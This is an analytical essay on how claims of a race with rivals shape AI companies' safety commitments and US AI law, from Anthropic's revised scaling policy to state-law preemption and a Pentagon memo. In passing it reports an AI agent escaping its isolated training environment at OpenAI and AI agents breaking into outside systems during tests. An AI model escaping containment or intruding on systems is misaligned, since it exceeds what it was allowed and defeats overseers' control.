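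Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping the protections it already had against chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. The company writes of the recommendations on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

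Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

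Anthropic also had other reasons for changing its policy. Policymakers in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the later requirements might have been impossible for one company to meet, since a RAND report found that the highest level of security would probably require help from national security agencies. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

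Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later partly accepted it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the clauses about rivals meant the promise was always conditional, although the company let people believe otherwise. They think it is better to be honest about this than to leave the promise in place and then break it. But they also point out that a company that stopped work would have sent a signal that was hard to ignore, whereas a report in which a company admits high risk while justifying a release will attract much less attention.

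Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. One change fits that description. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the few employees able to steal a model didn't much affect the risks in question. That may be correct, but a company that writes its own rules can always find a plausible reason to change them when they become inconvenient.

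The current policy still contains promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They apply to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
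- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is when competition is most dangerous. Anthropic added in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

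These promises are already relevant. The threshold is met when AI doubles the pace of progress, whether Anthropic has observed the doubling or only expects it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. OpenAI's best models are close behind, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon reach the same point.

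Until February, Anthropic's policy would have required it to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Now it must publish reports on the risks, have outsiders review them in some cases, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same dangers anyway, its board and a separate trust must approve. This makes the necessity argument a formal step in the company's decisions, which is better than leaving it unspoken, although Anthropic's executives and directors still judge it.

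### Restraint in 2026

Companies have also held back several times this year, though someone who had read only the clauses would expect them to have become steadily less careful. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards when it rewrote the policy, and it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained. The company says it did this "at a real competitive cost". Earlier in the year, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI slowed down alone, and two months later it was still one of the leading companies. This is good evidence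 that a company can survive a short pause, but it doesn't show that one could survive a pause of a year.

Many employees want a way to slow down. In July, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI co-founders Sutskever and John Schulman signed it.

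Amodei changed his public position as well. In January he ended an essay on AI's dangers with "We have no time to lose", which Häggström read as a call to press ahead. By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace". Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behavior that worries people, and studying them would have taught researchers little about it. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he now believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

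### Altman and Brockman's proposal, and Kaplan's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and Brockman called for shared limits. They still consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

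That sentence is inconsistent with the strongest necessity arguments, because someone who believed civilization would collapse without superintelligence couldn't promise never to build it. The sentence also goes further than the two men did in 2023, when they presented the difficulty of stopping as a reason to build.

Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, following Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief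 scientist, published the company's figures even though competitors can use them to judge its progress, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he doubted that this measure could serve as a limit, because it covers only the first stage of training and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which accounts for much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

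His last objection is serious, because a company could stay below the limit while its models kept getting better at automating research, the ability both companies most want to control. Pachocki did suggest combining perplexity with other measurements, and the two men don't seem to disagree much. The proposal itself has larger gaps. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

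The kind of limit also affects who gains. A cap on yearly growth, like the one OpenAI suggested in 2023, would keep the companies in roughly their present order, which suits the leader. A fixed threshold would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf says, OpenAI's proposal might hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI. The proposal could still be a good idea, but both companies have a stake in it.

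### What a company that believed the argument would do

A company that builds AI only because others will should want rules that bind everyone, since such rules would let it do what it says it would prefer. Williams and Freund made this point in the spring, when they judged that Anthropic was doing less to win stronger regulation than its own argument implied it should. Amodei has since partly met this criticism by proposing legislation in November that would include outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

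OpenAI's record is more mixed. In April, Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas, such as auditing and incident reporting, but also pointed to this lobbying. If Brockman opposes bad rules and supports good ones, as he could argue, the group he funds should be supporting binding limits on superintelligence by now.

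Such a company would also say in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't describe the evidence that would convince him. None of the three companies has published an estimate of how much it has sped up the field, although the whole argument depends on that number. Anthropic has the internal data to attempt such an estimate.

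A company that wanted a careful developer to finish first wouldn't mind if that developer were someone else. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Altman and Amodei now both say that superintelligence may be near and that people must keep control of it, but their companies are still competing.

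## How necessity claims shape law and public debate

A government that believes its rivals leave it no choice can loosen the rules for every company, while a company with the same belief can loosen only its own safeguards.

Normally, a government compares what a rule would cost with what it would prevent. Suppose a law requiring safety tests would cost AI companies $1 billion a year and prevent $3 billion of expected harm, so it is worth passing. Its opponents might answer that the tests would help China win the AI race, and that losing would cost their own country $10 trillion. If the law raised the chance of losing by one in 5,000, that would add $2 billion to its expected cost and cancel its net benefit.

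Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the outcome depends on which side bears the burden of proof. Opponents can demand proof that the law wouldn't slow America down at all, which supporters can't supply. The same arithmetic can also favor the law, though people who make necessity claims usually apply the enormous figure to only one side. If an AI catastrophe would also cost $10 trillion, a law that cut its probability by one in 5,000 would save an expected $2 billion.

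Arbel and Tokson argue that a debate about winning or losing also leaves little room for policies in between, such as shared safety standards, a measured pace for the most advanced models and international agreements on military AI. They complain that talk of a race presents deregulation "as necessary rather than as one policy option among several". They point out that for drugs, cars and power plants, governments weigh technological leadership against the harm an unregulated market can do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls giving up such regulation for AI a "Regulation Sacrifice", and finds that the arms-race argument against regulation appears in China as well as the United States.

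### How an issue becomes an emergency

In 1998 the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitization. In their account, a leader declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their country. If the audience, which may be voters, a legislature or officials, accepts this, the leader can take measures that people would normally resist. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorism in most countries, but governments usually treat only terrorism this way.

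*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares American, European and Chinese AI policy, explains that on this theory security is "not an objective condition" but a status that people create by persuading others. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people are easier to persuade when they have no experience of their own to compare with the claim. Few people know anything firsthand about military AI, but anyone can see whether their electricity bill went up after a data center opened nearby.

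In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Rita Floyd, who studies the ethics of security, argues that securitization is complete only when someone in power also behaves differently, as governments did during Covid-19, not when an audience merely accepts that a threat exists.

Securitization theory explains how people come to accept that something is a threat, but not whether the threat is real. In a symposium that opens with Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, the criminologist Ian Loader complains that scholars of securitization tend to assume the alarm is exaggerated without showing that it is. For example, calling the Soviet biological weapons program a grave threat in 1969 would have been both securitization and an accurate assessment.

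### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 started from the premise that the United States is in a race for global dominance and concluded that private companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". The plan called on federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to review the investigations it had opened under President Biden. It told agencies that fund AI projects to consider how strictly a state regulates AI before giving that state money.

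Trump had already made the largest change in January 2025, when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Arbel and Tokson describe that order's safety reporting requirements as basic. The plan's objection was that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That reasoning would justify repealing even a light rule if a more burdensome one might follow.

The rest of the plan was less one-sided. It left states free to pass "prudent laws", and recommended government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks, as well as research on controlling AI systems.

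### The campaign against state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered barring states for ten years from enforcing almost any restriction on AI. The 450-word provision was part of a large tax and spending bill (Tuquero, 2025). Its supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation and hold the country back in its competition with China. The policy analyst Adam Thierer had asked a House committee for a similar "learning period moratorium", so that the United States could stay ahead in "the race for global AI supremacy".

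*Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, published by Transformer, reports that the American Edge Project spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads between February and June 2024. In these ads, the group repeatedly argued that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. In May 2025 it moved to television and streaming with a campaign costing at least $1 million. Axios (2025) quoted the campaign's ad as saying, "America can't lose this race to China."

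The Senate wasn't persuaded. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz first tried to save the ban by cutting it to five years and exempting some laws, including ones that protect children and artists. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) replied that the new text "fixes nothing". The next day the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Project Liberty's *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes a second attempt in Congress, which failed that autumn.

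Trump then acted alone. In his order of December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". His other reasons included the cost to start-ups of complying with 50 sets of rules. The order couldn't repeal any state law, but it set up a task force of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Trump also told officials to draft a national law that would override state ones, except on subjects such as child safety and the states' own use of AI.

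Fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. This is a good argument for a single national law, but that law could be strict or weak. Trump needed the argument about the race to explain why the national standard should be "minimally burdensome".

Later proposals were more modest and included more concessions. In June 2026, House members of both parties proposed overriding state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine an override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Politicians normally open by asking for more than they need, but supporters' willingness to accept three years made it hard to believe that a ten-year override had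 been necessary.

The campaign has since moved to elections. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes a multimillion-dollar advertising drive by an offshoot of Leading the Future, the political group that OpenAI's Brockman helps fund. In New York, groups tied to OpenAI's investors attacked congressional candidate Alex Bores, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Groups backed by Anthropic defended him, and the two sides together spent more than $15 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026).

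The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that political groups focused on AI had spent $55.5 million on federal races by August. Yet researchers who collected more than 175 of the industry's ads found that most didn't discuss AI. The people paying for the ads may have concluded that other subjects win more votes.

### Hegseth's order to the Pentagon

The clearest American example of an emergency rule for AI is Pete Hegseth's memo of January 9, 2026, from the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Pentagon. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He argued that this was necessary because of a race in military AI, in which the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

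Several of Hegseth's instructions put the burden of proof on people who want to slow down. An office that refuses a data request from the War Department's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

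He had a reasonable case for moving faster. Models improve so quickly that one bought through a two-year procurement process would be badly out of date on arrival, and he wanted the newest ones in use within 30 days of public release. But he gave no estimate of either of the risks he was comparing. The monthly reports he ordered cover how fast the main projects deploy AI but not how often it fails, so the department may not learn whether he was right about the risks.

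The memo also required future contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a company's AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

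The administration has since restored some of the caution. Under a national security memo of June 2026, the government tests models itself and writes standards into its contracts, requiring AI to perform reliably, work in unexpected conditions and stay under a commander's control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* welcomes the precision of these standards, but notes that nobody has settled whether companies, courts, Congress or the president should decide which uses to prohibit.

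### Faster permits for data centers and power

The White House argued in the Action Plan that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. It called for an exemption from detailed environmental review for some data center work, a nationwide permit for building near wetlands and streams, and the use of federal land. It also wanted to stop power companies from closing some plants early. TIME reported that Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". On July 23, 2025, he signed an order to speed up federal permits, which is listed on the White House's *AI Action Plan* website.

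This is a better necessity claim than the one for banning state laws, because a data center clearly can't run without electricity and new power lines take years to approve. The plan also limited the environmental exemption to work that normally has no significant environmental effect. Still, a government can speed up permits by hiring more reviewers, or require data centers to pay for the power lines they need.

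Neither side has shown much interest in that middle ground. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a federal moratorium on AI and its data centers, the Texas Association of Business's *Fear Is Not a Policy Framework* (2026) responded that a moratorium would "hand a strategic advantage to global competitors like China". That is a fair objection to a national halt, but a much weaker one to a rule about who pays for a substation.

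### When rivalry justified tighter control

People have also cited rivalry with China to justify restrictions on AI. At a Senate hearing in 2023, witnesses argued that pausing AI would help China. But one of them, Jason Matheny, also wanted licenses for new models, limits on open models that people might misuse, and tight export controls, according to Fox News.

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has used export controls to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, at considerable cost to American chipmakers. But rivalry with China can support opposite policies. Some officials want to deny China the chips, while others want Chinese companies to stay dependent on American chips. The government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China and later tightened its limits again.

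In June 2026 Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order ruled out licensing. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the country now has a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials still wouldn't disclose how the framework worked.

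Those 19 days are modest evidence against the claim that any delay is fatal. The government took a leading company's best models off the market, and in December American models still held all ten top places in one independent ranking. The withdrawal didn't stop Anthropic's research, though, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a long pause in development.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement a voluntary accord the companies signed with Trump on September 29. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems during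 tests that summer, so rivalry was probably only part of the reason for the accord.

Officials have used the AI race to justify both removing rules and imposing them, so the race alone can't show whether a rule is a good idea. That depends on how much the rule would slow American companies and how much harm it would prevent. Secret controls have some of the same faults as a rushed waiver, because outsiders can't check whether the threat justified them or whether a milder measure would have worked.

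### What the public thinks

Appeals to national security can change people's opinions, at least about weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American survey experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 61% when the question presented the weapons as protecting US soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when it presented them as offensive and no more effective. Because the two versions differed in effectiveness as well as purpose, effectiveness may explain some of the 20-point difference.

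*Adopting AI* (2023), which draws on American surveys from 2018 and 2020, found a similar pattern. Average support for autonomous weapons rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question described a situation of high importance to national security. The paper suggests that people may set aside ethical concerns when such weapons seem necessary.

Neither result shows how claims about an AI race affect people's support for a law. A good experiment would describe the same testing law to two randomly assigned groups, mention China to only one, and compare their support. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on the laws and orders described above.

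*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to testing the trade-off itself. In its experiment, people in seven countries saw hypothetical policies with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing, although politicians talk about a race most when they discuss military AI.

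Americans who see AI as risky are considerably more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced AI, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). Age, sex and income matter much less. Conservatives were somewhat more likely than others to support bans, which may help explain why the moratorium on state laws lost so many Republican votes.

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, so the results don't measure voters' views on AI safety or China. The votes also took place where opposition was already strong,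 and a voter may want America to have more data centers as long as another town hosts them. But appeals to national need didn't outweigh local concerns in these votes.

Necessity claims have done best where the fewest people had to accept them.

| Request | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal Biden's order on AI | The president | Granted |
| Ban state AI laws for ten years | The Senate | Rejected, 99–1 |
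| Challenge state AI laws in court | The president | Granted |
| Waive Pentagon rules that slow AI | The secretary of defense | Granted |
| Speed up federal data center permits | The president | Granted |
| Allow data centers locally | Voters in ten states | Refused in nearly every measure |

This pattern means that the people who granted most of these requests already believed in the race. It doesn't prove that the claims are weak, because presidents can act more easily than legislatures on almost anything.

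### When an emergency does justify speed

Defenders of speed reply that some emergencies are real, and that a government that insists on its usual procedures can lose. In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and concluded that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The Allies had good reason to think this way about the atomic bomb in 1942.

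Floyd's theory suggests when the reply succeeds. She thinks emergency measures are permissible if the threat is real and sufficiently probable, and leaders sincerely intend to protect what they say they are. The measures must also do more good than harm and have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. This is looser than Article 25, the rule in international law that excuses an act only if it was the only way to avert the danger, because leaders don't have to wait until everything else has failed.

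However, people who make necessity claims usually say that a government *must* act. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, Floyd argues that emergency measures become a duty only after a less harmful option has been tried and has demonstrably failed. Congress had no duty to ban state AI laws, because it had never tried a national standard. Even to show that a ban was permissible, supporters needed evidence that it would protect America's lead better than a national standard could.

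A government can hurry without giving up its main safeguard, as the United States did with Covid-19 vaccines. In 2020 it paid companies to manufacture doses before their trials had finished, to avoid losing time if the vaccines worked. The companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Hegseth could similarly pay for more testers and have them start testing a model before its public release, when the government may already have access to it.

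Floyd also holds that leaders must end emergency measures once the threat has passed. Hegseth expects the military race to last "for the foreseeable future", so his waivers have no natural end. Each waiver could instead expire after six months unless the department showed it was still needed and had done no serious harm. The Pentagon could then move just as fast in a crisis, and the burden of proof would return to the people asking for the exception.
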